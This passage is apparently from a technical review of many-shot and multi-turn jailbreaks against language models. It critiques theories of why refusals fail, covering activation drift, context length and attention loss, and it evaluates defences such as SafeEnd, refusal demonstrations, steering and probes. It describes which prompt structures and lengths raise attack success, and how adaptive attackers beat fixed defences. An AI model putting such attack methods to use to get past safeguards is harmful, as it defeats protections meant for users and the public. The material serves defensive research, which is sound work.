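Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation leaves out some details of model architecture, token selection and training. Those omissions might explain small errors in a prediction. The missing link is a larger problem, because without it the theory makes no prediction about the prompt.

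### Why an average doesn't grow with more examples

Even if reading the examples did cause the gradient step in the formula, the formula wouldn't explain why the attack gets stronger as examples are added, because it averages the gradients over the N examples. If each example alone would move the activation by 0.5 units in the same direction, the average is 0.5 whether the prompt contains 1 example or 256.

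Chen and colleagues found that the centres of the clusters in their plot moved, which the averaged formula doesn't predict. Averaging more examples reduces noise, as in Anthropic's 2024 toy model, but less noise would tighten each cluster and leave its centre in about the same place.

One could replace the average with a sum, as in the formula for explicit fine-tuning. With 0.5 units per example, the predicted displacement would be 8 units at 16 shots. But the total step would also be 16 times as large, and the straight-line approximation works only for small steps. In the one-weight example, a step 16 times as large lowers θ by 1.6. The approximation then predicts a negative activation, 9 − 6 × 1.6 = −0.6, while the exact value is 1.4² = 1.96. With smaller steps, the approximation would still fail, but at a longer prompt.

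In Dherin and colleagues' regression experiments, each further piece of context changed the implicit weight update by less, and the changes approached zero. This is more like Bigelow and colleagues' formula for persona questions, where each new example adds less evidence, than like a fixed displacement per example. A theory of drift needs to explain how quickly the effect of each example shrinks, but the expansion has no term for this.

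### Crossing to the harmless side does not guarantee compliance

All of Qwen's points were on the harmless side at 16 shots, but in their main results, Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate of 39.5% at 32 shots, on requests from the HarmBench benchmark. If the drift overcomes refusal, requests that have crossed to the harmless side should usually get an answer, yet most of these attacks failed.

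The reported figures are inconsistent. In a separate test of longer prompts, the attack success rate for Qwen rises from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256. For Llama, the rate is 63.5% at 32 shots in the main results, but in the test of longer prompts the same figure appears as a peak at 64 shots. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but most attacks on Qwen failed at 32 shots in both sets of results.

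The comparison is imperfect because the requests in the plot may have been easier to jailbreak than those in the benchmark, and the automated judge, Llama Guard 3, may have missed some harmful answers. An answer can also be too confused or useless to count as harmful. To settle the question, the researchers could have recorded whether the model answered each request in the plot and compared the two groups.

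In the test of longer prompts, the attack's success rate on Qwen also kept rising after the points had crossed the boundary. Something besides which side of the boundary an activation is on therefore affects the answer. It could be the distance beyond the boundary, movement in one of the thousands of dimensions the plot leaves out, or a process at other token positions. Llama's results are harder to explain with the theory, because the success rate peaked at 64 shots although the prompts went up to 256. If every example pushed the activation further in the same direction, more examples should not have made the attack less successful.

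Crossing might be necessary for compliance, even if it isn't enough. Showing that would take an intervention, such as moving the activation back to the harmful side and checking whether the model refuses again. Chen and colleagues did not do this. Their defence, which adds a refused request after the attacker's message, is a poor substitute because it changes the text as well as the activation. They also say the added text moves the harmful request's activation back, but the causal mask prevents later text from affecting the activations of earlier tokens.

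### Tests that could support the theory

The most basic missing control is a prompt that puts 16 harmless questions and helpful answers before the same harmful request, with the attack's layout and about as many tokens. If the activation moved just as far, the drift would be an effect of length, format, or seeing an assistant answer every question. If it moved much less, the content of the harmful examples would be a more likely cause.

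A further control could keep the harmful questions but replace the answers with refusals. These examples would cover the same topics as the attack, but fine-tuning on them would push the model towards refusal. The theory therefore implies that they should move the activation in roughly the opposite direction, or at least keep it from crossing. The identity alone does not imply this, so the experiment would test the part of the theory that the algebra does not establish.

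Researchers could also compare the drift with real fine-tuning. They would fine-tune a copy of Llama on the harmful pairs, run it on the request without any examples, and measure how its activation differed from the original model's. If this difference and the many-shot drift pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1, the theory would have its first direct support. Using COLD-Steer would take less compute, because it can estimate the effect of a gradient step without training the model.

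A high similarity would need a baseline. Any method that makes a model comply might move its final activation in a similar direction, simply because the model is about to begin a similar answer. A roleplay jailbreak with no examples could provide that baseline. Controls are also needed here because Deutch, Magar and colleagues found that untrained models scored about as well as trained ones on measures of similarity to gradient descent.

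If fine-tuning and prompting are equivalent, they should also fail in the same cases. In Anthropic's tests, prompts containing only examples about discrimination did not make Claude 2.0 answer requests about deception. If a small amount of fine-tuning on the same examples did make a model answer them, the two processes would differ in an important way.

Chen and colleagues report no control with harmless examples and no measurement of fine-tuning gradients. As of October 2026, there seem to be no independent replications of the drift experiment and no published replies to the theory. The code and both models are publicly available, so other groups could run most of these tests. Until they do, the drift is a plausible but preliminary observation about two small models, and its equivalence to harmful fine-tuning is a hypothesis.

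## Attention loss and context length as competing causes

The drift experiment had no control with harmless text. Kim and colleagues had run such controls in 2025, though they measured attack success, not activations. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful examples, harmless questions and answers, essays, or meaningless text. They concluded that context length matters more than content. If so, the model may not need to learn anything from the examples for the attack to succeed.

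### Success rates up to 128,000 tokens

Kim and colleagues tested chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on 50 harmful requests, after discarding requests that models answered when asked directly. GPT-4o judged the responses. Each prompt began with an instruction that either described an ordinary helpful chatbot or was a publicly known jailbreak. The table shows attack success rates with harmful examples of about 250 tokens each.

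| Model and instruction | 0 shots | 2 shots | 8 shots | 32 shots | 128 shots | 256 shots | 512 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 4% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, jailbreak | 3% | 49% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, jailbreak | 10% | 6% | 9% | 4% | 4% | 7% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreak | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

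With the ordinary instruction, almost all of the rise in compliance came in the last doubling of the number of examples, close to the longest context the models support. Context length could explain this, but accumulating evidence from the examples could produce a similar curve. If each example adds the same amount to the log odds of compliance, a curve that matches Llama 70B's 4% at 256 shots and 78% at 512 gives 0.5% at 128 shots and 0.05% at zero. The measured rate at 128 shots was 6%, but that was only three requests out of 50.

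The curve for Llama 70B with the jailbreak instruction is harder to explain this way, because it rises, falls almost to zero and rises again. More evidence for compliance shouldn't make compliance less likely. Kim and colleagues found similar phases in other models and took them as a sign that the attack exploits something besides in-context learning.

Some of the early peak may come from the particular examples in the prompt. In a separate experiment that repeated a single harmful example, Llama 70B's success rate after one shot had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points across runs. In the main experiment, the standard deviation was less than 3 points, which suggests that the runs used the same few examples when prompts were short.

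### Length, number of examples and topic

Longer prompts usually contain more examples, so Kim and colleagues also filled the context with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded against Qwen 7B 92% of the time when the examples were long, 4% when they were medium and 2% when they were short. The number of examples alone therefore doesn't determine success. But the long examples also contained about 16 times as much harmful text as the short ones, and in Bayesian accounts longer examples provide more evidence.

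Comparing prompts of equal length is a better test of the length explanation. At about 8,000 tokens, Llama 70B answered 6% of the requests after 8 long examples, 2% after 32 medium ones and 68% after 128 short ones. These results conflict with the claim that length is the main factor, at least in the middle of the length range. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the density of examples affects when success starts to fall, but in this comparison density makes a larger difference than most changes in length do.

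The topic of the examples mattered less than it had in Anthropic's experiments. The same 50 requests followed each set of single-topic examples, so the topics can't always have matched the requests. At full length, Llama 70B still answered 89% to 100% of the requests after examples about crime, cybersecurity, privacy or psychological harm. It answered 78% after adult content and 43% after discrimination, the topic that had also failed to transfer in Anthropic's test. Varied examples had no consistent advantage over single-topic ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Anthropic's because they used public datasets, which could contain less unfamiliar material than newly generated examples.

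### Contexts without harmful examples

The next table compares different kinds of text at about 128,000 tokens. All of these prompts used the jailbreak instruction, so the first row shows the effect of that instruction alone.

| Text in the context | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 36% | 2% | 3% |
| Harmful questions and answers | 87% | 14% | 0% | 85% |
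| Harmless questions and answers | 71% | 4% | 2% | 33% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 10% | 12% | 4% | 76% |
| Essays | 68% | 16% | 0% | 15% |
| Meaningless prose | 18% | 27% | 5% | 95% |

Harmful examples are not necessary for a high success rate in these conditions. Harmless questions and answers might still provide some evidence that the assistant answers everything. Meaningless prose contains no assistant, yet it had the largest effect on Llama 70B.

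However, the results don't support a simple effect of length. Llama 70B's success rate ranged from 15% to 95% at the same length. The two kinds of meaningless text raised its rate to 76% and 95% but had little effect on Qwen 7B's. For Qwen 14B, every long context in the table lowered the success rate below that of the jailbreak instruction alone, but most of the full-length sets of harmful examples on a single topic raised it to between 57% and 72%. Some long contexts may have made the instruction less effective, while others may have made refusals less reliable.

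Kim and colleagues don't report the same tests of harmless text with an ordinary instruction. Their results therefore show that some long contexts make a known jailbreak more effective, but not that length alone makes a model answer harmful requests. The judge adds some uncertainty because it was instructed mainly to decide whether the model had accepted or rejected the request. A useless response could count as a successful jailbreak if the model had agreed to help.

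A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after chat training suggests why harmful examples were not always the most effective. The base model was more vulnerable after harmful examples than after harmless ones, as expected if in-context examples act as evidence. Chat training reversed this pattern. Meta had reported fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 models against many-shot attacks, so the chat models may have learned to treat harmful examples as a reason to refuse. If so, they are poor models for testing whether content or length causes refusal to fail in models without such training.

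The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers was also a misleading guide to refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. It fell steadily as examples were added, while attack success stayed close to zero over most of the range of example counts. Particular harmful texts can therefore become more probable without the model refusing noticeably less often.

*When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested how context length affects agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, by adding 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of random, relevant or irrelevant text before or after the task. By 100,000 tokens, performance had fallen by more than half on both harmless and harmful tasks, even in models that accept a million tokens or more. Refusal rates rose in some models and fell in others. Worse overall performance could therefore weaken refusal, but it could also leave a model unable to complete the harmful task, which would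 lower a success rate that counts only useful answers.

### Attention to the harmful request

A long context could weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the request. Attention weights sum to one, so each added token reduces the share left for the others. If a 20-token request shares a prompt with 5 other tokens and all have equal scores, the request gets 80% of the attention. With 2,005 other tokens, it gets 1%. For the request to keep its 80% share, each of its tokens would need a score about 6 points higher than those of the other tokens, which would multiply its weight by about 400.

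Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, argue that a loss of attention to the request is common to many jailbreaks. For each attention head, they added up the weights that the prompt's final position gave to the tokens of the harmful request. They then divided this total by the total for the request alone:

attention rate = attention to the request during the attack / attention to the request before the attack

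If a head gives 40% of its attention to the request when the request appears alone and 10% when the attack text surrounds it, the attention rate is 0.25.

The measurements covered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, using 100 harmful requests. The main attack was GCG, an automated method that gradually changes a nonsense suffix until the model complies. In Gemma, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end. The suffix stayed at 60 tokens throughout, so an increase in length can't explain the fall.

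In many-shot jailbreaking prompts, Hu and colleagues replaced a random share of the example text with the placeholder "x", varying the share from all of it to none. As they restored more of the text, attack success rose and attention to the request fell. The placeholders should have kept the prompts roughly the same length, so dilution by length alone is an unlikely explanation. But ordinary words, harmful or not, may attract more attention than a row of x's, so harmless examples would have been a better control.

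The test also used only eight examples, because longer prompts did not fit in memory, so it isn't evidence about how attention changes over hundreds of examples. Even a large loss of attention to the request at the final position doesn't prove that the model has lost track of it, because information about the request can still reach that position through tokens in between that attended to the request in earlier layers.

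### Sharpening attention as a defence

If a loss of attention causes the jailbreak, restoring it should bring back refusals. Hu and colleagues tried this by dividing the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by a temperature T below 1, which makes high scores stand out more:

new weightᵢ = A × exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and A is the total attention the prompt received before the change. The sum covers all tokens in the prompt, so the prompt's total attention is unchanged.

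Suppose A is 1 and a prompt has only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. Their attention weights are 73% and 27% at T = 1, and 88% and 12% at T = 0.5. Lowering T therefore increases attention to the harmful request if the request has the higher score, but reduces it further if the attack text does.

Hu and colleagues expect the defence to help whether it raises or lowers the model's attention to the request, because more attention may trigger a refusal and less may stop the model from giving a relevant answer. This makes the defence more likely to work, but a lower attack success rate then can't confirm their explanation. To confirm it, they would have to show that attention to the request rose in the cases where the model began to refuse.

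They tested the defence on successful prompts from GCG, many-shot jailbreaking and two other attacks. They compared it with two existing defences, Token Highlighter, which weakens the parts of a prompt that contribute most to compliance, and SmoothLLM, which combines the answers to 20 randomly altered copies of the prompt. The win rate is the share of ordinary prompts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's answer. The figures are averages over the four models.

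| Defence | Attack success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% |
| Attention sharpening | 51% | 80.7% |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% |

Attention sharpening needs no extra passes through the model and no gradients, but half of the attacks still succeeded. Its effect varied by model, with attack success falling to 28% in Gemma but only to 75% in Mistral. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because the 100% baseline includes only prompts that had already succeeded. The models' outputs were partly random, so some of these prompts might have failed on a second attempt without any defence.

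In a separate test, GCG optimised its suffixes against the protected models. Average success fell from 42% without the defence to 34% at T = 0.4 and 23% at T = 0.2. This is better evidence that the defence makes GCG harder, because the test did not start with only successful attacks. The results don't show how well sharpening works against many-shot attacks, since the main test combined all four methods.

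### Representations in multi-turn attacks

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied Crescendo, an attack that begins with apparently harmless questions and moves towards a harmful request over several turns. They tested it on Llama 3 8B and on a version with circuit breakers, a form of fine-tuning that disrupts the model's activations when it starts to produce harmful text. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original and 54.2% against the protected version. In earlier work, circuit breakers had reduced the average success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8%.

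To see how the conversation affected the models' representations, the researchers took five successful attacks, kept the final harmful answer fixed, and varied how many of the preceding turns the model could read. They classified each token of the final answer using probes trained on single-turn harmful and harmless answers. The probes were more than 99% accurate on new single-turn text. With more of the conversation in the context, they generally classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. Most of the drop usually came when the researchers added just one earlier turn.

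Putting the whole conversation into a single user message had almost no effect on the classifications, so the models didn't seem to treat their own earlier replies differently from text supplied by the user. Hiding those replies increased the share of tokens classified as harmful in some conversations but changed little in others. Replacing the conversation with a direct harmful request consistently increased that share.

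Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo works because no single turn looks harmful enough to trigger a refusal. This explanation fits many-shot attacks less well, because they are full of openly harmful questions. Yet activations shifted towards those of harmless text in both kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues measured activations at the final token before the answer, while Bullwinkel and colleagues measured them in the answer itself, so the two shifts may have different causes.

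Both results may also partly reflect the presence of earlier context. In both studies, the researchers used isolated messages to define the difference between harmful and harmless text, then applied it to longer prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might detect some other difference between single-turn text and Crescendo conversations. Placing an unrelated harmless conversation before the same answer would help test this. Their study did not include many-shot prompts.

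### What the four accounts predict

The table compares the predictions of four accounts with the available results. "Implicit update" means the claim that examples act like harmful fine-tuning. The algebraic identity behind this claim holds for any prompt, so the identity alone makes no predictions.

| Test | Accumulated evidence | Implicit update | Attention loss | General degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
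| Harmless filler | Meaningless text should have little effect. Conflicts with Llama 70B, though only with a jailbreak instruction. | Meaningless text should not push towards compliance. Same conflict. | Success should rise if filler draws attention from the request. Untested, as no study measured both. | Refusal should weaken with length. Mixed results across models. |
| Order of examples | No effect if examples are independent. Agrees with random shuffles. | No effect if updates simply add up. Agrees with random shuffles. | Depends on which examples draw attention. Untested. | No effect. Agrees with random shuffles. |
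| Off-topic examples | Varied topics should transfer better than one narrow topic. Anthropic's results agree; those of Kim and colleagues are mixed. | Should transfer as far as fine-tuning on the same examples. Untested. | Topic should matter only if it changes attention. Untested. | Topic should not matter at equal length. Conflicts with the range of 43% to 100% on Llama 70B. |
| Late refusal example | One refusal among many should have little effect. Conflicts with the large effect that Chen and colleagues found. | Should push towards refusal. Agrees in direction, but the size is unexplained. | Should help if it draws attention to the harm. Untested. | A few extra tokens should not restore refusal. Conflicts with the same result. |

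The results on order are weak evidence for any account. Kim and colleagues shuffled their examples five times, and at full length the success rate with medium-length harmful examples had a standard deviation of at most 6 percentage points. But random shuffles rarely produce extreme arrangements, such as all the most relevant examples at the end. Testing such arrangements could distinguish attention loss from the other accounts.

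### Which accounts can be true together

Some of these accounts are compatible because they describe the attack at different levels. The Bayesian formula relates the prompt to the answer without specifying what happens inside the model, while attention loss is a claim about how information moves through the model. For example, a model could respond to accumulating evidence by attending more to the examples and less to the request.

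The implicit weight update is another way to describe the effect of attention, so a jailbreak caused by a loss of attention to the request still has an exact implicit update.

Attention loss could also produce activation drift. Suppose the request contributes (1, 0) to an activation and the examples contribute (0, 1). If the request's share of the attention falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.2, the activation moves in a straight line from (0.8, 0.2) through (0.5, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.8). Distraction alone could therefore cause the nearly linear drift that Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the attack involves more than distraction.

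The main dispute is whether the content of the examples matters. Length alone can't explain why examples about discrimination failed against Claude 2.0. But harmful content can't be the only cause either, because meaningless prose, combined with a jailbreak instruction, raised the success rate against Llama 70B from 3% to 95%. Both causes may contribute, with content more important in some models and length more important near the limit of the context window. Researchers could separate their effects by using an ordinary instruction instead of a jailbreak, fixing the prompt length and varying only the content, then repeating the test at several lengths. They would also need to measure the model's performance on ordinary tasks at each length, to distinguish a loss of refusal from a general failure to process the prompt.

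## Defences applied while the model runs

A company that hosts a model can defend it without changing its weights by adding text to the prompt, altering activations, checking prompts and answers with a separate classifier, or restricting prompt length. These inference-time defences are quick to deploy, and some don't require access to the weights. By comparison, fine-tuning Claude 2.0 to resist the long-prompt attack only delayed it.

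### A warning around the prompt

The most effective defence in Anthropic's 2024 paper was a two-part warning. A paragraph before the prompt told Claude 2.0 that the coming question might be a trick or might be harmless, and that the model was free to refuse. A one-sentence reminder followed the request. With 205 harmful examples in the prompt, the warning cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. It also kept the rate low for shorter attacks, with as few as 8 examples.

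The paper's main text presents these as results for deception requests, but its appendix describes 256 requests from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because without a defence Claude 2.0 answered 72.7% of deception requests after 205 examples, while the average over the four categories was 59.2%, much closer to 61%. With 256 requests, a 2% rate means about five harmful answers.

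Anthropic did not test the two parts of the warning separately, so it is unclear whether the paragraph before the attack helped. It also did not measure whether the warning made the model refuse harmless requests, and left that to future work.

### Refusal examples before the attack

If examples of compliance can weaken refusal, examples of refusal might strengthen it. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this In-Context Defense. The host starts every conversation with one or two harmful questions, each followed by a refusal.

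This defence worked well against some attacks that contain no examples. On Vicuna, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, two refusals reduced the success rate of nonsense suffixes developed on other models from 60% to 4%. The defence increased running time by at most 2%, and Vicuna's score on MT-Bench fell only from 6.68 to 6.59. But suffixes optimised against the protected model itself still succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 95% without the refusals.

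Refusals were less effective against harmful examples. The table shows attack success on Vicuna when the prompt began with the host's refusals and continued with the attacker's examples.

| Refusals at the start | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 56% |

Anthropic found the same weakness in longer attacks. Placing twenty refusals before a 205-shot prompt lowered its success rate only from 61% to 54%. A host could add more refusals as attacks get longer, but Anthropic considered this impractical.

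Wei and colleagues explain the effect of examples with a model much like the Bayesian accounts. They treat the language model as a mixture of a harmful component, with weight λ, and a safe one, with weight 1 − λ. Each harmful example favours the harmful component by at least Δ in log-likelihood, and each refusal favours the safe one by at least as much. To bring the model's risk within ε of the harmful component's, it is enough to have

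k ≥ (1/Δ) (ln 2 + ln 1/λ + ln 1/ε)

harmful examples. For refusals, 1 − λ replaces λ. With λ = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and Δ = 1, the formula gives 9 harmful examples but only 4 refusals, because a trained model already favours the safe component.

That result applies to prompts with only one kind of example. If every example counts equally, a prompt with h harmful examples and s refusals has

log odds of the harmful component = ln[λ/(1 − λ)] + Δ(h − s)

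Each refusal then cancels one harmful example, so 20 refusals against 205 harmful examples leave the equivalent of 185. Judging by the attack's average success rates against Claude 2.0 at 128 and 205 shots, removing 20 examples should lower the rate by about 3 percentage points. Anthropic observed a fall of 7 points, which is compatible with this estimate given the sample size.

The formula also implies that the order of the examples does not matter, but Wei and colleagues suggested that a host could place the refusals after the existing conversation instead.

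### SafeEnd: one refusal after the request

Chen and colleagues tested that placement in 2026. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds the same short exchange after every user request, before the model answers. In the exchange, a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant declines.

The researchers used four attacks, each with requests from the HarmBench and AdvBench benchmarks. Two were ordinary many-shot jailbreaking and Crescendo. The third, PANDAS, strengthens many-shot prompts with praise and better-chosen examples. In the fourth, X-Teaming, several models cooperate on a multi-turn attack. The table gives the attacks' success rates without and with SafeEnd, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

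| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot, HarmBench | 63.5% → 4.2% | 39.5% → 3.5% | 10.2% → 4.5% | 10.5% → 4.2% |
| PANDAS, HarmBench | 68.0% → 4.5% | 44.0% → 3.8% | 10.5% → 4.7% | 10.8% → 4.5% |
| Crescendo, HarmBench | 77.0% → 0.0% | 48.8% → 0.0% | 46.0% → 0.0% | 57.0% → 0.0% |
| X-Teaming, HarmBench | 60.0% → 0.0% | 42.0% → 0.0% | 89.3% → 0.0% | 36.4% → 0.0% |
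| Average of all eight tests | 76.7% → 2.3% | 45.2% → 1.9% | 46.6% → 2.3% | 40.0% → 2.1% |

Chen and colleagues report an average of 2.8% for Llama with SafeEnd. Their eight individual results average 2.3%, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. In-Context Defense, with ten refusals at the start, reduced Llama's average only to 66.5%, while the fine-tuning methods MTSA and MUSE reduced it to 33.3% and 30.3%.

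Without any defence, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only about 10% of the many-shot requests, so their results are mainly evidence about multi-turn attacks, where the improvement was much larger.

SafeEnd also kept the attack's success rate low as the number of examples grew from 32 to 256. The rate stayed at or below about 4% on Llama, 3.5% on Qwen, and 2.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Without protection, it reached 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3 at 256 examples.

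SafeEnd had little measured effect on the models' ordinary abilities or response time. Llama's average over seven ability tests fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 78.1% to 77.8%. Other models also changed little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's largest drop was 0.7 points, on a long-document test. SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds to a 64-shot query, compared with 0.3 seconds for ten refusals at the start.

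The researchers measured needless refusals on two sets of harmless prompts, XSTest and OKTest.

| Defence | Llama, XSTest | Llama, OKTest | Qwen, XSTest | Qwen, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 8.0% | 19.3% | 1.6% |
| SafeEnd | 9.2% | 8.4% | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| MUSE | 28.0% | 17.0% | 25.6% | 11.6% |

The rate for Qwen on OKTest doubled, but it remained low.

### Position mattered more than the number of refusals

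Chen and colleagues also moved the exchange to other places in the prompt. The results are for Llama.

| Attack | No refusal | Refusal at the start | Refusal in the middle | Refusal after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot, HarmBench | 63.5% | 58.0% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Many-shot, AdvBench | 74.8% | 69.0% | 51.2% | 4.5% |
| Crescendo, HarmBench | 77.0% | 71.5% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| Crescendo, AdvBench | 86.2% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 0.0% |

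Many-shot HarmBench requests succeeded 58.0% of the time with one refusal at the start of the prompt and 55.0% with ten. Moving a single refusal to the end had a far larger effect than adding nine more at the start. This conflicts with the formula in which examples count equally wherever they appear.

Chen and colleagues explain SafeEnd with their theory that harmful examples act like fine-tuning. They write the total shift in the activation at the request x as

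ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

The added refusal contributes the last term and pulls the activation back. But the causal mask prevents text after the request from changing any activation at the request, so ΔZ_safe(x) is exactly zero for SafeEnd's placement.

The position test adds to this problem for the theory. The refusal worked best at the end of the prompt, where it can't change the request's activation, and poorly at the start or in the middle, where it can. SafeEnd must therefore act at later positions, where the model processes the refusal and begins its answer.

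One could revise the theory so that the counter-update acts on the activation at the last token of the whole prompt. An implicit weight update for that activation does exist, but one exists for any added text, so its existence doesn't explain why a refusal works. Chen and colleagues also propose that a refusal produces an unusually large gradient because safety training maps many harmful requests to a narrow set of refusals. They did not measure these gradients, and a large gradient alone would not explain why the same refusal has so little effect when it appears earlier in the prompt.

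Recency is a simpler explanation. The last assistant reply before the answer is now a refusal, and attention heads that continue recent patterns could make another refusal more likely. Anthropic's successful warning also ended with a reminder right after the request, while its less successful refusals came before the attack.

Scores on mathematics and XSTest barely changed, which suggests that the effect depends on the request, since a model that only copied the last reply would refuse harmless requests too. A head that matches loosely could produce this selective effect if it predicts a refusal only when the original request resembles the harmful question in the added exchange. The exchange may also act as a cue for how an assistant should treat harmful requests.

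Putting the refusal between the attack and the request would help distinguish these explanations. The refusal would still be recent there, and it could also change the request's activation. If a counter-update at the request matters, this position should work at least as well as SafeEnd's. Putting a harmless exchange of the same length after the request would show how much of the effect comes from interrupting the attack's pattern. Chen and colleagues do not report either test.

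### Does the model still answer the request?

SafeEnd adds a question after the user's. A model could reply to the added question, repeat its refusal or write something irrelevant. Llama Guard 3 would classify all of these replies as safe, so they would all count as successful defences.

The results on ordinary tasks are evidence that models usually return to the original request when it is harmless, because a model that lost track of the question would be unlikely to keep its accuracy on school mathematics. This may not hold after hundreds of examples, and the tests of needless refusals used ordinary prompts. A useful test would place a harmless request after a long series of harmful examples, add SafeEnd, and measure whether the model answers the request.

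SafeEnd reduced the success rate of two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, to 0.0% in all 16 tests across four models, an unusually uniform result. Consistent refusal would produce it, but so would replies that no longer address the conversation. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the replies addressed the original request, which human raters could check by reading a sample.

### Limits of the SafeEnd tests

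The main results and the test of longer prompts give the same undefended success rates for different numbers of examples, so a host can't tell exactly which attack length the main comparison represents. The reduction in success rate is large whichever length it was.

The prompts also seem to have been fairly short. Chen and colleagues list an average of 2,649 tokens for GPT-4o and 4,357 for DeepSeek-V3 with SafeEnd in place, while Anthropic's 205-shot prompts had nearly 70,000. SafeEnd might work just as well at that length, since the refusal would still be next to the answer, but these tests don't show that it does.

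Every harmful question in the many-shot examples also opens with the same three words as the question in SafeEnd's exchange. This similarity could help a model transfer the refusal to the attacker's request. It can't explain the results on Crescendo, which doesn't use that format. Tests with differently worded many-shot prompts would show how much the similarity matters.

The largest gap is that neither the main experiments nor the appendix tests an attack designed to defeat SafeEnd, although Chen and colleagues call for more work on adaptive adversaries. SafeEnd adds the same published text to every prompt, so an attacker can prepare for it. Suffixes from other models succeeded only 4% of the time against Vicuna protected by In-Context Defense, but suffixes developed against that defence succeeded 75% of the time. Until someone runs a similar test on it, the low attack success rates reported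 for SafeEnd apply only to attackers who don't know about the defence.

### Steering as protection

A host with access to the model's activations could use activation steering to push the model towards refusal or away from a harmful persona at every step, without adding text. In the persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, moderate steering shifted the many-shot curve, so the model needed more examples before it took on the persona.

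The same formula implies that a long enough prompt can overcome any fixed amount of steering. In the earlier invented case, the log odds of the persona are −6 + √N after N examples. A steering effect of −10 keeps the log odds at or below zero for up to 256 examples, and keeping them there for 1,024 examples takes an effect of −26. Longer context windows therefore need stronger steering, but the formula held only for moderate steering.

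Small changes in steering also matter near the crossover. With 64 examples, a steering effect of −3 gives a 27% probability of a persona answer, and an effect of −1 gives 73%. A host would need to steer well past the crossover, because an attacker could use a few more examples or more persuasive ones.

Another drawback of steering by adding the refusal direction is that models also refuse harmless requests. A host could steer only when a detector finds an attack, but the defence would then depend on the detector.

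### Limits on activations

A more selective method is to leave an activation alone while it stays in its normal range and correct it only when it moves too far. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) use limits on activations to stabilise a model's default persona in *The Assistant Axis*. If v is a direction of length one and τ is the lowest acceptable value along it, a limit of this kind changes an activation h to

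h′ = h + max(0, τ − v·h) v

Suppose τ is 3. An activation with a value of 5 along v stays the same. If the value falls to 1, the rule adds 2 to bring it back to 3. The correction grows with the drift, so the host doesn't have to guess the length of the attack.

Setting a minimum value along the refusal direction would make the model refuse harmless requests, because they normally have low values along it. A direction for the ordinary assistant persona is more suitable if harmless requests and refused harmful requests both have high values along it. The minimum would then correct the model only when the prompt moves it away from that persona.

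A limit controls only the directions the host applies it to. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that affect refusal, so a prompt might weaken refusal through one the limit doesn't cover. To learn whether a limit stops many-shot attacks, researchers would need to measure attack success over a wide range of prompt lengths and how well the model learns harmless tasks from examples. They would also need to check that the chosen direction keeps its meaning in a long conversation.

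### Why a probe can fail late in a conversation

Probes also depend on stable directions. A safety probe scores each activation along a direction and flags those that score above a cut-off. Researchers usually choose the direction and the cut-off using short prompts, and a long context can invalidate either.

Suppose a probe flags requests that score above a cut-off of 0, and that in short prompts harmful requests score 2 and harmless ones −2. If a long context lowers every score by 3, harmful requests score −1 and harmless ones −5, so the probe misses every harmful request, although the two groups are as far apart as before. Moving the cut-off to −3 would fix this. But if the context reverses the scores, so that harmful requests score −2 and harmless ones 2, moving the cut-off can't fix the probe.

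The drift that Chen and colleagues observed could cause either problem. They did not plot harmless requests after the same harmful examples, so it isn't clear whether harmful and harmless requests would still have been separable.

Lampinen and colleagues found the more serious failure in probes for factual accuracy, whose scores reversed for questions about the topic of a conversation. Choosing another layer would probably not have helped, because the reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model, as soon as a probe could reliably detect factuality, and remained fairly consistent in later layers. The scores reversed even though the researchers had used the target conversations to choose the layer.

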